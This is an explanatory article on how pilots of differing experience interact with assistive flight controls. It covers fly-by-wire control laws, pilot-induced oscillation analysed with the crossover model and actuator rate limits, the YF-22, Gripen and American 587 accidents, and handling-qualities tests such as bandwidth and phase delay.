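# How Pilots of Different Experience Interact with Assistive Flight Controls, and How the Combination Is Tested

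## What assistive flight controls do and who flies with them

Assistive flight controls are computer functions that help a pilot fly an aircraft by hand. Some steady the aircraft against gusts. Others trim it, keep the pilot from commanding an unsafe speed or angle, or turn a movement of the stick into a simple result, such as a fixed bank angle. Airliners have had them for decades, and simple versions are now available on light helicopters. Companies developing eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, are counting on automation to reduce the pilot's workload.

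These functions work together with a pilot, who watches what the aircraft does, compares it with what he or she wanted, and corrects any difference. Safety therefore depends on the pilot's habits as well as on the software, and those habits differ greatly between a test pilot, an airline captain and someone at the controls for the first time.

### One movement of the stick

A pilot hand-flying an Airbus A330 raises the nose by easing back the sidestick. The sidestick is an inceptor, the general word for any stick, lever, pedal or knob through which a pilot commands an aircraft. In an older aeroplane, the control column moves the elevator at the tail through cables or hydraulic valves, and the pilot feels the airflow pushing back. The A330 is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers read the stick and command the elevator.

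*Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes how moving the stick raises the aircraft's nose. The stick's signal goes to five flight control computers, which also receive airspeed, altitude, attitude (how far the aircraft is pitched and banked), flap and landing gear positions, and accelerometer readings. The computers calculate the required elevator deflection using a control law, a set of equations that relates these inputs to movements of the control surfaces. Hydraulic actuators then move the elevator, and the nose rises. Sensors measure the change, and the computers adjust the elevator again. Meanwhile, other units send data to the cockpit displays, where the pilot reads the new attitude and decides whether to move the stick further.

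One feedback loop therefore runs through the computers and a slower one through the pilot's eyes, judgement and hands. Mistimed corrections can contribute to a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's inputs and the aircraft's responses keep each other swinging back and forth.

In normal flight the A330's stick commands load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which people on board feel as g. In simplified form, the commanded load factor is n = 1 + kδ, where δ is the stick's deflection and k is the same at every speed. When the pilot lets go, δ falls to zero, n returns to 1 and the aircraft holds its path. A level turn at bank angle φ needs n = 1/cos φ, which is about 1.19 at 33°. The computers supply the extra lift up to that angle, but beyond it the pilot has to pull back on the stick, as in an older aeroplane.

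With this arrangement, a pilot who learned to feel a loss of airspeed through the weight of the controls must get it from the displays instead. For landing, Airbus deliberately brings back the old habit of holding the stick back through the flare. Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, quoting the manufacturer's training manual, explains that the control law changes at 100 feet to a direct link between stick and elevator, with a nose-down term that the pilot must counter.

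### The functions by name

Stability augmentation means automatic systems that provide or improve an aircraft's stability. This definition comes from *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on autopilots and related systems for large aeroplanes. One of its examples is the yaw damper, which reduces side-to-side swings of the nose. On the R44, a light helicopter, the system holds a steady attitude by making small corrections to the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor, according to Robinson Helicopter's maintenance manual (2024). The pilot feels a light force towards the centre and can push through it without switching anything off.

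Trim holds a control surface where the flight condition needs it, so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. Automatic trim makes this adjustment for the pilot. For example, when an A330 pilot extends the flaps with the stick at neutral, the computers adjust the tail and the aircraft stays level. Automatic trim freezes above 33° of bank or 1.3 g, or when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

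A response type is the quantity that a control movement commands. Hoh, Arencibia and Heffley (2020), in *Piloted Simulation of Helicopter Advanced Flight Control Systems and Tradeoff with Displays*, compared several in an FAA-sponsored experiment on a NASA motion simulator. Suppose the pilot pushes the cyclic forward and then lets it return to centre:

| Response type | While the pilot holds the push | After release |
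|---|---|---|
| Attitude command | The nose settles at a fixed angle | The nose returns to its original angle |
| Rate command | The nose keeps dropping at a steady rate | The nose stays at the angle it has reached |
| Airspeed command | The helicopter accelerates to a new speed | The helicopter returns to its original speed |

A pilot used to attitude command who lets go of a rate-command stick will wait for the aircraft to recover on its own, which it won't do. This error is called negative transfer, in which a habit that worked on one aircraft causes a mistake on another.

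Envelope protection is software that prevents or resists commands that would take the aircraft past safe limits. On the A330, it limits bank to 67° even at full sideways stick, and limits pitch to 30° nose up and 15° nose down. The Boeing 777 resists such commands instead. According to SKYbrary, its controls get heavier once the pilot passes the limit, but a pilot who keeps pushing can still go beyond it. Pilots who move between the two types have to learn which kind of limit to expect.

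A flight director displays cues, often two bars, that show the pilot how far to pitch and roll to follow a path such as the descent to a runway, but it does not move the control surfaces. An autopilot steers the aircraft itself, for instance to hold a selected altitude.

The names of these functions don't reliably show where one ends and the next begins. Robinson describes stability augmentation as the primary mode of its autopilot. In its guidance for pilots, the FAA links stability augmentation with "hands on" flying and autopilots with "hands off" flying, but places attitude retention in either group. Hoh and colleagues classify a system as augmentation if the pilot flies with the stick, collective lever and pedals, and as an autopilot if the pilot flies with buttons and switches. That rule is best suited to comparing pilots because it depends on what they do with their hands.

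All this help depends on working sensors and computers. Faults in two of the A330's air-data units put the aircraft into a reduced control law without bank angle protection. After more serious failures it drops to direct law, which has no protections and no automatic trim. In the 777's secondary mode, the pilot loses the autopilot, envelope protection and yaw damping, and the elevator and rudder are more sensitive at some speeds. The pilot then has to deal with the fault while flying a less forgiving aircraft.

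### Four categories of automation

Regulators need to know how much of a job the automation does and how much the pilot still does. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) proposes four categories, each defined by three yes-or-no questions.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
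| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Assistive automation contributes to a task that the pilot completes. Supervised automation completes the task while the pilot watches for bad performance, ready to take over. Alternative automation can run without the pilot watching, but it may not work in every condition, and the pilot does the task when it does not. Autonomous automation must handle every condition, since nobody can step in.

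The scheme covers small aeroplanes, airliners and drones. According to the trade publication The Air Current, Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on flight deck human factors, has stressed that the scheme applies to all automation, not only artificial intelligence. It does not assume that aviation is heading for full autonomy, whereas the European regulator's roadmap expects fully autonomous airliners some time after 2050.

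The FAA categorizes automation by task and avoids labels such as "autonomous aircraft". The category can therefore vary within a single flight. When an airline pilot follows the flight director's bars down to the runway by hand, the automation is assistive. If the pilot engages the autopilot for the same descent, the automation is supervised. A remotely piloted aircraft might avoid other traffic autonomously while a person on the ground supervises its route.

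The answer also depends on how finely one divides the work. Automatic trim is assistive if the task is "fly the approach by hand". If the task is "keep the aircraft in trim", it looks more like the alternative category, because the A330's computers do all the trimming in normal flight and the pilot takes over only in direct law. The FAA accepts that designers may have to break a broad task into smaller ones before they can set requirements for the system and the pilot. It also warns that a pilot has to predict how all the automated tasks will behave together, early enough to intervene. Mode confusion begins when the pilot is wrong about what the automation is doing.

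### The people at the controls

Researchers have tested these systems with people of very different flying experience. People who have never flown have no flying habits to unlearn, but they have little sense of when an aircraft is responding abnormally. Student pilots have some habits, but these are new and incomplete. Private pilots fly without pay, often alone and in small aircraft. In the US, eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* requires them to have at least 40 hours of flight time to qualify in a single-engine aeroplane, including 20 with an instructor and 10 solo.

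Line pilots fly routine airline service. The FAA ordinarily requires at least 1,500 flight hours, including 500 cross-country, for an airline transport pilot certificate. These are minimums, and many line pilots have flown far more.

Hoh and colleagues used four test pilots, three from the FAA and one from industry, because a central question was whether each control system deserved certification, and test pilots have experience making that judgement. Four test pilots can give an informed verdict on a control system, but they cannot show how widely ordinary pilots would differ in using it.

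All these groups include both aeroplane and helicopter pilots, whose training differs. Helicopters are inherently unstable, and Helicopter Maintenance Magazine's *Understanding Helicopter Automatic Flight Control Systems (AFCS)* notes that instructors teach students from the first day never to take their hands off the controls. This habit can cause trouble when those pilots move to sophisticated helicopters that normally fly hands-off. Airbus's training manual, by contrast, advises pilots who sense over-control to release the sidestick. In the magazine's simplified account, the power lever also has different effects, with more power increasing airspeed in an aeroplane and height in a helicopter. An eVTOL that hovers like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane may surprise pilots of either background.

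### Four meanings of experience

Experience is usually measured in total flight hours, which is a crude measure because the total does not show whether the pilot, another crew member or the autopilot was flying. A new airline transport pilot has logged more than 37 times the minimum hours required of a private pilot, but may have flown few of them by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance to airlines on controlling an aircraft's path and energy, reports that airline pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually just take-off and landing. A long-haul pilot who hand-flew ten minutes of every ten-hour flight would get under 17 hours of hand-flying in a thousand logged hours. Some pilots on long flights with extra crew may get less than that.

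Recent practice is therefore separate from overall experience. The FAA finds from accident, incident and operational data that manual flying skills can degrade, and it urges airlines to let pilots practise with different combinations of flight director, autopilot and automatic thrust switched on or off. It advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

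Pilots also differ in their experience with a particular type of aircraft. The United States requires a separate qualification, the type rating, for each large or jet-powered model, and a veteran of one model can be a beginner on another. Hoh's test pilots were a mild example, as they were experts in judging how a helicopter handles but new to the simulator's advanced displays. One day of training did not make them proficient, so the researchers prompted them when they had trouble entering a revised route.

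Two pilots with equal hours may also have practiced different things in training. The FAA cautions that familiar exercises, such as a hand-flown approach on one engine, may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests less scripted tests, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, no automatic thrust and no guidance from air traffic control. Such a test requires cognitive skills as well as physical ones, meaning the ability to assess a situation, solve problems and make decisions. In the accident and incident reports that the FAA reviewed, manual flying errors during abnormal events showed a pattern of weakness in these cognitive skills.

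An experiment that compares "experienced" with "inexperienced" pilots may be varying any or all of these four things. A difference between line pilots and private pilots could come from flight hours, habits formed on one aircraft type, or a recent simulator session.

### The pilot in the safety case

Certification has long dealt with this variety by assuming a competent pilot who responds in time. The US rule for autopilots and related systems on large aeroplanes, reproduced in the FAA circular, forbids hazardous deviations from the flight path after a malfunction. This limit is based on the assumption that the pilot begins to correct "within a reasonable period of time". The rule also limits the disturbance an autopilot may cause when it disconnects in abnormal conditions. Recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

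Those requirements are sensible for an aircraft that thousands of people will fly, but they describe one notional pilot. Some real pilots will recognise a failure at once, some will take much longer, and some will do the wrong thing. In its 2025 framework, the FAA names this as one of the challenges of automation: "traditional methods for assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behavior". Two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, had already shown how heavily safety can depend on pilots responding as assumed.

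The FAA also acknowledges that, while pilot qualification is based on the premise that pilots need knowledge and skills to manage the automation, there is currently no method for determining which traditional knowledge and skills they could do without. This second gap matters most for aircraft designed to need less pilot skill.

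## How a pilot's corrections turn into oscillation

A pilot who corrects promptly and in the right direction can still make an aircraft oscillate, because there is a delay between a correction and its visible effect. If the pilot corrects strongly before the previous correction has taken effect, each one overshoots, producing a pilot-induced oscillation. Despite the name, the pilot is only half of the control loop. The other half is the aircraft and its control system, and poor design there can also contribute to the oscillation.

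### A correction that arrives late

Suppose the nose is 2° too low. The pilot notices and pulls back, but for the first few tenths of a second nothing seems to happen, so the pilot pulls harder. The nose then rises past the target before the pilot's release takes effect. The pilot pushes forward, again late, and the nose drops too far. Each overshoot is smaller than the last if the corrections are gentle, but larger if they are strong enough.

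A pilot's gain is how strongly the pilot corrects a given error. The same pilot may leave a small pitch error uncorrected for several seconds in cruise but respond to it with a sharp pull just above a runway.

Engineers often describe this loop with the crossover model of Duane McRuer, co-author with Ezra Krendel of the standard text *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974). Near one particular frequency, the pilot and the aircraft together behave roughly like this:

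Yh(s) · Yp(s) ≈ ωc · e^(−τs) / s

Yh stands for the pilot and Yp for the aircraft, and their product relates the error the pilot sees to the movement the aircraft then makes. Dividing by s means that a steady error produces a steady rate of correction. The term e^(−τs) is a delay of τ seconds. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) includes both transport delays and the lag of nerves and muscles in this delay. The crossover frequency, ωc, measures how hard the pilot is working and is higher for a pilot with higher gain. Its unit is radians per second, and 3 rad/s is about one full swing every two seconds.

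Pilots bring the loop into this shape by adapting to the aircraft. If the stick commands a pitch rate, the pilot only needs to correct in proportion to the error. If the aircraft responds more sluggishly, the pilot must also respond to how fast the error is changing, which amounts to anticipating the error.

The formula shows how much delay the loop can stand. For a steady swing at frequency ω, the strength of the loop is ωc/ω, which equals 1 at crossover. The division by s makes the response lag the error by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. The delay adds another ωcτ radians. If the total reaches half a cycle, or π, a correction meant to oppose the swing arrives just in time to push it along, and the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the lag still to spare:

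phase margin = π − (π/2 + ωcτ) = π/2 − ωcτ

With a delay of 0.3 s and a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s, ωcτ is 0.9 radians, or 52°, which leaves a margin of 38°. Now suppose the control system adds 0.1 s of delay through filtering and computation:

| Total delay | Margin at 3 rad/s | Margin at 5 rad/s | Loop becomes unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 38° | 4° | 5.2 rad/s |
| 0.4 s | 21° | None: unstable | 3.9 rad/s |

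A pilot working at 5 rad/s would barely keep control of the first aircraft and would lose control of the second. The last column comes from setting the margin to zero, which gives ωc = π/(2τ). At that limit, one full oscillation lasts four times the delay, or 1.2 s for a 0.3 s delay.

Pilots have a small stability margin in demanding tracking tasks. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) puts the typical margin at a factor of about 1.5 in gain, which corresponds to a phase margin of 30° in the crossover model. A 50% increase in the loop's gain, whether from the pilot or the aircraft, would use up that margin.

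The formula applies only to a single control loop at frequencies around crossover, as *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) explains. It also treats delay as constant, but the delay grows in the most violent oscillations.

### When the actuator cannot keep up

Every actuator has a top speed. The control surface follows its command closely until the command calls for faster movement than the actuator can produce. The surface then falls behind, and the lag depends on how large and fast the command is.

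An elevator command that swings 10° either side of neutral at 3 rad/s changes at up to 10 × 3 = 30°/s. If the actuator can move the elevator at only 15°/s, the elevator moves at full speed all the time and reverses only when the command returns to the elevator's position. In a quarter of a cycle (0.524 s), the elevator moves 15 × 0.524 = 7.9° from neutral, which is its peak deflection. The command falls back to 7.9° at 38° of phase after its own peak, because cos 38° is about 0.79. The elevator therefore lags the command by 38° of phase, or 0.22 s at this frequency.

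In general, for a command of amplitude A and an actuator that moves at its top speed R throughout the cycle, the lag is arccos(πR/2Aω). Doubling or halving the command gives these results:

| Commanded swing | Actual swing | Added lag | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5° | ±5° | None | None |
| ±10° | ±7.9° | 38° | 0.22 s |
| ±20° | ±7.9° | 67° | 0.39 s |

Increasing the input from ±10° to ±20° produces no extra elevator movement, only more delay. A pilot who senses a weak response and moves the stick further will make matters worse.

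In the earlier example, 38° was the entire margin of a pilot working at 3 rad/s. That comparison is slightly too simple, because the elevator also moves less than the pilot commands, which weakens the loop and offsets some of the harm. In the National Research Council's analysis, steady control jumped suddenly to oscillation only when the pilot already had less than 20° of margin. Test programmes can miss such conditions partly because they are rare.

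In some older aircraft, the stick stiffens when a valve in the hydraulic actuator reaches its stop, so the pilot can feel that the actuator has reached its limit. Fly-by-wire removes that physical link. Unless designers recreate the feel artificially, the pilot gets no direct sign that the control surface is lagging behind the stick.

An unstable fighter's computers also need the control surfaces that carry out the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft stable. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), of Saab, put the typical phase margin of a control system like that of the company's Gripen at 45° and warned that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces it. Saturation can therefore degrade both the pilot's loop and the stabilising loop at once.

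### Three categories of oscillation

McRuer (1995) proposed sorting these events by the kind of pilot and aircraft behaviour behind them, and the National Research Council adopted three categories.

In a Category I oscillation, the aircraft responds in proportion to the pilot's inputs throughout. The oscillation is usually caused by too much delay or an over-sensitive aircraft, and the pilot can often end it by relaxing their grip. Boeing found an example while investigating an oscillation that occurred as a 777 touched down in July 1994. Test pilots tried to capture and hold an exact pitch attitude while rolling along the runway, but a small oscillation made this extremely difficult in normal mode. The task was much easier in secondary mode, which is simpler and has no envelope protection, and the oscillation did not appear. Assistance that helps during most of a flight can therefore make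 a particular precise task harder.

In Category II oscillations, the actuators reach their limits of speed or travel. These oscillations can begin abruptly, as one did in a test of a backup control module for the US Navy's F-14. The module cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10°/s. Knowing the risk, the team approached a tanker in stages, and the aircraft handled well to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket. On contact, it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°, before the probe came free.

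A later flight with a similar oscillation produced better data. The pilot's pitch inputs tripled in the seconds before contact, when the pilot stopped holding position on the tanker's fuselage to within feet and began aiming at the basket to within inches. The gradual approach had tested the aircraft at every distance, but never with the pilot gain needed for the last few feet.

Category III covers more complex cases, in which the aircraft's response or the pilot's way of controlling it changes partway through. A new control mode or a change in flaps or landing gear can cause this. The pilot may then keep making corrections that suited the aircraft before the change.

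The sensitivity of the stick can also change with how far the pilot moves it. Designers often make the response gentle near the centre, for precision, and steeper further out. In the council's example, the outer slope is three times the inner one. If the pilot moves the stick a third further than the point where the slope changes, that extra third adds as much command as all the movement before it, so the total command doubles. Twice the command for 1.33 times the stick movement is a 1.5-fold increase in overall gain, which uses up the entire typical reserve.

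### Two fly-by-wire fighters

On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, made two low passes at Edwards Air Force Base for photographs. On the second go-around the pilot selected afterburner and raised the landing gear, and the aircraft began pitching up and down about 40 feet above the runway. After four or five swings it hit the ground. The pilot, who escaped, had at first thought that something had broken.

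Raising the gear had changed how much pitch rate the aircraft commanded for a given stick movement. The aircraft also used thrust vectoring, which swivels the engine nozzles to help it pitch. Engineers had not designed or analysed the control laws for vectoring at low speed and low altitude, and test procedures required the crew to switch it off there. The team left it on, so the pilot unexpectedly found the stick much more sensitive close to the ground.

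The flight recording shows signs of rate limiting. The aircraft oscillated at 0.67 Hz, or about 4.2 rad/s, and the horizontal tail moved roughly 20° each way at its maximum speed of 60°/s. Moving constantly at that speed, the tail would cover about 22° each way per cycle, so it must have been at its rate limit nearly all the time. The change in stick sensitivity started the oscillation and the slow actuators sustained it, so the accident has features of both Category II and Category III. Later piloted simulations failed to reproduce the oscillation.

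Sixteen months later, a Saab JAS 39 Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), the pilot had 4,364 military flying hours, including 115 on the Gripen, and had flown about 50 displays in it. The pilot had also survived the crash of a Gripen prototype in 1989.

The accident began when the automatic roll trim, an assistive function, disconnected during a slow, steep left turn. The pilot had exceeded the display's limit of 20° for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the trim was designed to disconnect above that angle. Without the trim, the pilot had to hold the stick about 2° to the right because the aircraft's weight was uneven from side to side. The pilots' manual did not describe this change.

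The pilot then rolled out of the turn with almost the same stick movement as in practice. The movement started from 2° right and briefly reached full command, and the roll acceleration was about 25% higher than in practice. The aircraft rolled past level. The pilot reversed the stick, the control surfaces began moving at maximum speed, and delays grew in both roll and pitch. About 2.5 seconds after the roll-out began, the aircraft was beyond control. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported mostly minor injuries.

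The effective delay in pitch rose from under 0.1 s to about 0.8 s, according to an analysis quoted by the National Research Council. Adding 0.7 s to the 0.3 s of the worked example would lower the stability limit to 1.6 rad/s, or one swing every four seconds. No pilot trying to level a fighter at low altitude would correct that slowly. Engineers had delayed all cockpit warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms, and the rate-limiting warning came on after the pilot had already lost control.

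SHK attributed the accident to an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver. Every Gripen had the same flaw. The developers knew that violent inputs could push the aircraft past its limits, but judged that a pilot would not fly that way. SHK found this judgement reasonable, but thought the existing data on oscillation warranted deeper analysis. Saab's own landing simulations had shown that pilots struggled to keep control once the wing surfaces were moving at their maximum speed more than about 2% of the time. FlightGlobal reported that Saab later added 11 filters that limit stick commands as the surfaces approach that speed.

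### American Airlines 587

The fighters crashed because the control system responded in a way experienced test pilots did not expect. When American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, crashed, investigators also had to consider what the airline had taught its crew.

On 12 November 2001, shortly after take-off from New York, the aircraft flew through the wake of a Japan Air Lines flight ahead of it. The first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel and pressed the right rudder pedal, then alternated full left and right pedal. Within about seven seconds the vertical stabiliser, the fixed fin that carries the rudder, broke off. All 260 people on board and five people on the ground died. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the US accident investigators' report, the loads on the fin had reached about twice the maximum its designers expected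 in service. The pedal inputs caused those loads, not the wake. If the first officer had stopped pressing the pedals at any time before the fin broke, the aircraft's natural stability would have brought it back towards straight flight.

Rudder is a poor way to control roll in an airliner because the response comes late. Pressing the right pedal first swings the nose to the right, so the aircraft meets the air partly sideways. This sideslip then rolls it to the right. If the pilot reverses the pedal, the roll can continue in the original direction until the sideslip reverses too. This is the lag described in the crossover model, but aerodynamics causes it here rather than software.

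The A300-600's pedal design made this worse. On earlier A300 models, a given pedal movement produced less rudder at higher speed, so the aircraft's response stayed about the same. On the A300-600, Airbus limited how far the pedal could travel. At 250 knots, the aircraft responded twice as strongly to a given pedal movement as at 165 knots, and its pedal forces were the lightest of the airliners the NTSB compared. At 240 knots, the pedal reached its stop after about 30% of the travel available on the ground, so the first officer may have believed that most of the rudder was still in reserve. According to Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal*, an American Airlines official testified that, before the accident, no pilot would have expected about 1¼ inches of pedal movement to give full rudder at 250 knots.

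American's simulator training may have wrongly taught pilots that wakes can overturn an A300 and that full control inputs do little at first. In one exercise, pilots took off behind a heavy jet and the aircraft rolled about 10° one way, then past 90° the other. To ensure the roll got that far, the airline had programmed the simulator, without the pilots' knowledge, to suppress the effect of the wheel and pedals for up to 10 seconds or until the bank reached 50°. In the real aircraft, the first officer's inputs worked at once, and the violent response could easily have felt like the effect of the wake.

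The parties disagreed about how to divide the blame. FlightGlobal's *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident* quotes a consultant's study, which suggested that the sensitive rudder could encourage an oscillation. That would make the pilot's inputs partly an effect of the design. Airbus replied that the aircraft had met its certification requirements and that American's training encouraged dangerously heavy use of the rudder. The board found that the first officer's excessive inputs had produced the loads, and it listed both the rudder design and the training as contributing factors. A later NTSB letter records that two members voted against a change that put the design first among the contributing factors.

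There is evidence that both the training and the rudder design contributed. In 1997, on a Boeing 727, the same first officer had responded to a wake with rapid, alternating full pedal, and told the captain that the training called for it. The habit therefore did not depend on the A300-600's pedals. But other pilots also used the rudder, in 11 of 33 in-flight upsets in a special study of voluntary safety reports, most of them caused by wakes. A design that turns a modest pedal movement into full rudder is risky when so many pilots might make that movement. The training made the first pedal input more likely, and the design made it larger and harder to interpret.

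### What practice changes in the loop

Beginners mostly react to errors they can already see. With practice, they start to anticipate errors from how they are developing and from what they know of the aircraft. Eventually they can fly familiar manoeuvres with rehearsed inputs and correct only the remaining error.

Hovering a helicopter shows why a beginner needs anticipation. The National Research Council observes that beginners often try to control position directly, by moving the stick whenever the helicopter drifts from its spot. Tilting the helicopter makes it accelerate, which changes its speed and then its position. The steps from acceleration to speed and from speed to position each add a quarter of a cycle of lag, or half a cycle in total. If air resistance is ignored, a pilot who tilts the helicopter in proportion to its position error has no phase margin even with instant reactions,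 and any delay makes the hover unstable, however gentle the corrections.

A trained pilot controls attitude first and responds to drift speed as well as position. If the pilot gives 1 m/s of drift the same weight as 1 m of displacement, this anticipation recovers 63° of phase at 2 rad/s. A delay of 0.3 s takes away 34°, which leaves a workable margin of 29°. Much of the skill lies in choosing what to respond to, and moving the controls faster would not make up for a wrong choice.

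Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied how beginners acquire such skills. In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) trained 38 people who had never done the task to control roll and pitch together in a stationary simulator, and measured how their skill grew and how much of it they kept over time. In experiments of this type, a computer disturbs the display with a mixture of sine waves, and researchers fit a pilot model to the recorded stick movements. Researchers can then estimate a person's gain, delay and anticipation separately, whereas a single tracking-error score combines their effects.

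Related training experiments have found that beginners gradually change how they use visual and motion cues, and need a good deal of practice before their control strategy settles. People who trained in a fixed simulator kept adapting after they moved to one with motion. In one experiment that involved both pitch and roll, learning had stronger effects in pitch. A beginner may therefore look settled in one axis or simulator while still learning in another. However, these experiments used steady tracking tasks, so they did not test how a newly trained person behaves when the task suddenly becomes urgent.

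Practice does not necessarily make the loop more stable. For example, a beginner who tracks at 3 rad/s with a total delay of 0.35 s would have a phase margin of 30°. If practice cut the delay to 0.3 s, the margin would rise to 38°. But if the pilot then tracked faster, at 3.5 rad/s, the margin would fall back to 30°, and the pilot would fly more precisely but be no safer against a sudden increase in delay.

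Rehearsed inputs depend on the aircraft being in the state in which the pilot rehearsed them. The Gripen pilot rolled out using the movement that had worked in practice, but started with the stick 2° off centre. On flight 587, the first officer may have reproduced a response from a simulator whose controls did not work like the real ones. Both are forms of negative transfer, and both surprised the pilot and called for immediate correction.

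### Beginners, experts and urgency

Saab's tests of an earlier fighter, the J-35, suggest that pilots are more prone to oscillation when they are new to an aircraft. Of 15 oscillations recorded in 1960, seven occurred when a pilot was flying the type for the first time, and the other eight happened to pilots who had flown it before. First flights can have made up only a small part of the test programme, so unfamiliarity probably raised the risk considerably. These pilots were already qualified, though, so the tests are weaker evidence that people new to flying are more prone to oscillation.

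The National Research Council treats many beginners' oscillations as a normal and usually harmless part of learning. The aircraft settles when the pilot lets go, and practice cures the problem. Severe oscillations can happen even to "the very best, most well adapted pilot" when the task demands more precision than the pilot and aircraft together can give. One cause is excessive delay in the aircraft, which practice does not remove.

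Experts also fly with higher gain when the stakes are high. *Neural mechanisms underlying catastrophic failure in human-machine interaction during aerial navigation* (2016) cites earlier research suggesting that aggressiveness, high workload and tight margins may all contribute to oscillation. In the Space Shuttle's last approach-and-landing test, in 1977, the pilot had a precise task to perform near the runway. *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation* reports that, close to touchdown, the pilot was moving the hand controller through 20° from end to end at 3 to 3.5 rad/s. This was enough to exceed the rate limit in pitch.

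The Gripen investigation offers a rare comparison of the same pilots in calm and demanding conditions. SHK reproduced Saab's averages for the stick activity of three test pilots, landing in similar turbulence in flight and in a simulator:

| Test pilot | Stick activity in flight | Stick activity in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 24 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 |

All three test pilots were more active on the stick in flight than in the simulator. SHK attributed this to the simulator's simple visual scene, its lack of motion and the absence of real stress. Pilot 2 was more than twice as active in flight as pilot 3. Three pilots are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that test pilots do not all fly with the same gain.

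None of this proves that experts are more prone to severe oscillation than beginners, because most well-documented cases come from development programmes, where nearly all the pilots are test pilots. A fair comparison would give pilots of different experience the same aircraft, the same task and the same sudden demand for precision. On the present evidence, beginners are more likely to produce mild oscillations while they learn, but pilots of any experience can produce oscillations in a flawed aircraft when they urgently need to fly it precisely.

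Letting go of the controls is usually the first remedy, but a pilot 40 feet above a runway may not have room to do so. It would have worked on flight 587 if the first officer had recognised what was happening. The National Research Council found in 1997 that airline pilots had little or no exposure to such oscillations and no training in spotting the first signs, and the NTSB repeated this finding in its report.

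## Predicting and rating how an aircraft handles

Handling tests assess an aircraft's handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can make it do a given task. They give engineers evidence about how pilots fly an aircraft, whereas Saab had relied on a judgement about how pilots would fly the Gripen.

Engineers first calculate the aircraft's response from a mathematical model. Pilots then fly that model in a simulator, and finally fly the aircraft itself. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) recommends feeding simulator results back into the calculations, because a fault costs less to fix the earlier a team finds it. Engineers can calculate the response for a huge number of combinations of speed, weight and failed parts, but they have to assume how the pilot behaves. A simulator adds a real pilot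 at no physical risk, but only flight adds full motion and real stress.

Bailey and colleagues also advise teams to let pilots start with a simulated version of an aircraft they already know, so that they learn how the simulator itself affects their judgement. They further advise teams to search deliberately for handling problems, including worst-case combinations of tolerances and failures. This advice causes managers the most trouble, because it can look to them like searching for reasons to fail.

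### Bandwidth and phase delay

One widely used calculation starts with a test in which the pilot or a computer moves the stick back and forth, slowly at first and then gradually faster, while instruments record the aircraft's attitude. At higher frequencies, the attitude swings less and lags further behind the stick. At a frequency called ω180, the lag reaches 180°, or half a cycle, so the nose is at its lowest when the stick is furthest toward nose-up. At that frequency, as in the crossover model, simple proportional corrections reinforce the swing.

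The bandwidth is the highest frequency at which a pilot making such corrections could work with a reasonable margin. For a rate-command aircraft, it is the lower of two frequencies:

- the frequency at which the lag is 135°, which leaves 45° in hand;
- the frequency at which the response is twice as large as at ω180, so that the pilot could double the gain before the loop became unstable.

The phase delay, τp, measures how quickly the lag grows beyond ω180:

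τp = ΔΦ / (57.3 × 2ω180)

Here ΔΦ is the extra lag, in degrees, between ω180 and twice that frequency. The factor 57.3 converts degrees to radians, so τp is in seconds when ω180 is in radians per second.

Suppose an aircraft takes a pitch-rate command, builds up the rate with a time constant of 0.25 s, and has a pure delay of 0.1 s from filtering and computation. At frequency ω, its attitude lags the stick by 90° + arctan(0.25ω) + 5.73ω. This comes to 180° at 5.9 rad/s and 229° at twice that frequency, so ΔΦ is 49° and τp is 49 / (57.3 × 11.8), or 0.07 s. The lag is 135° at 2.4 rad/s. The doubled response occurs at a higher frequency, 3.8 rad/s, so the bandwidth is 2.4 rad/s. The second row of the table adds another 0.1 s of delay:

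| Pure delay | ω180 | ΔΦ | Phase delay | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5.9 rad/s | 49° | 0.07 s | 2.4 rad/s |
| 0.2 s | 4.0 rad/s | 64° | 0.14 s | 1.8 rad/s |

The extra tenth of a second nearly doubles the phase delay and cuts the bandwidth by a quarter. ADS-33, the US Army's handling standard for military helicopters, plots phase delay against bandwidth on charts with boundaries between good, tolerable and poor handling. The boundaries depend on the task, since tracking a target requires more bandwidth than gentle manoeuvring.

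The Neal-Smith criterion combines a simple pilot model with the aircraft. Engineers adjust the pilot model until the combined system tracks as tightly as the task requires. They then measure how much anticipation the pilot model had to supply and how strongly the combined system tends to overshoot, which indicates workload.

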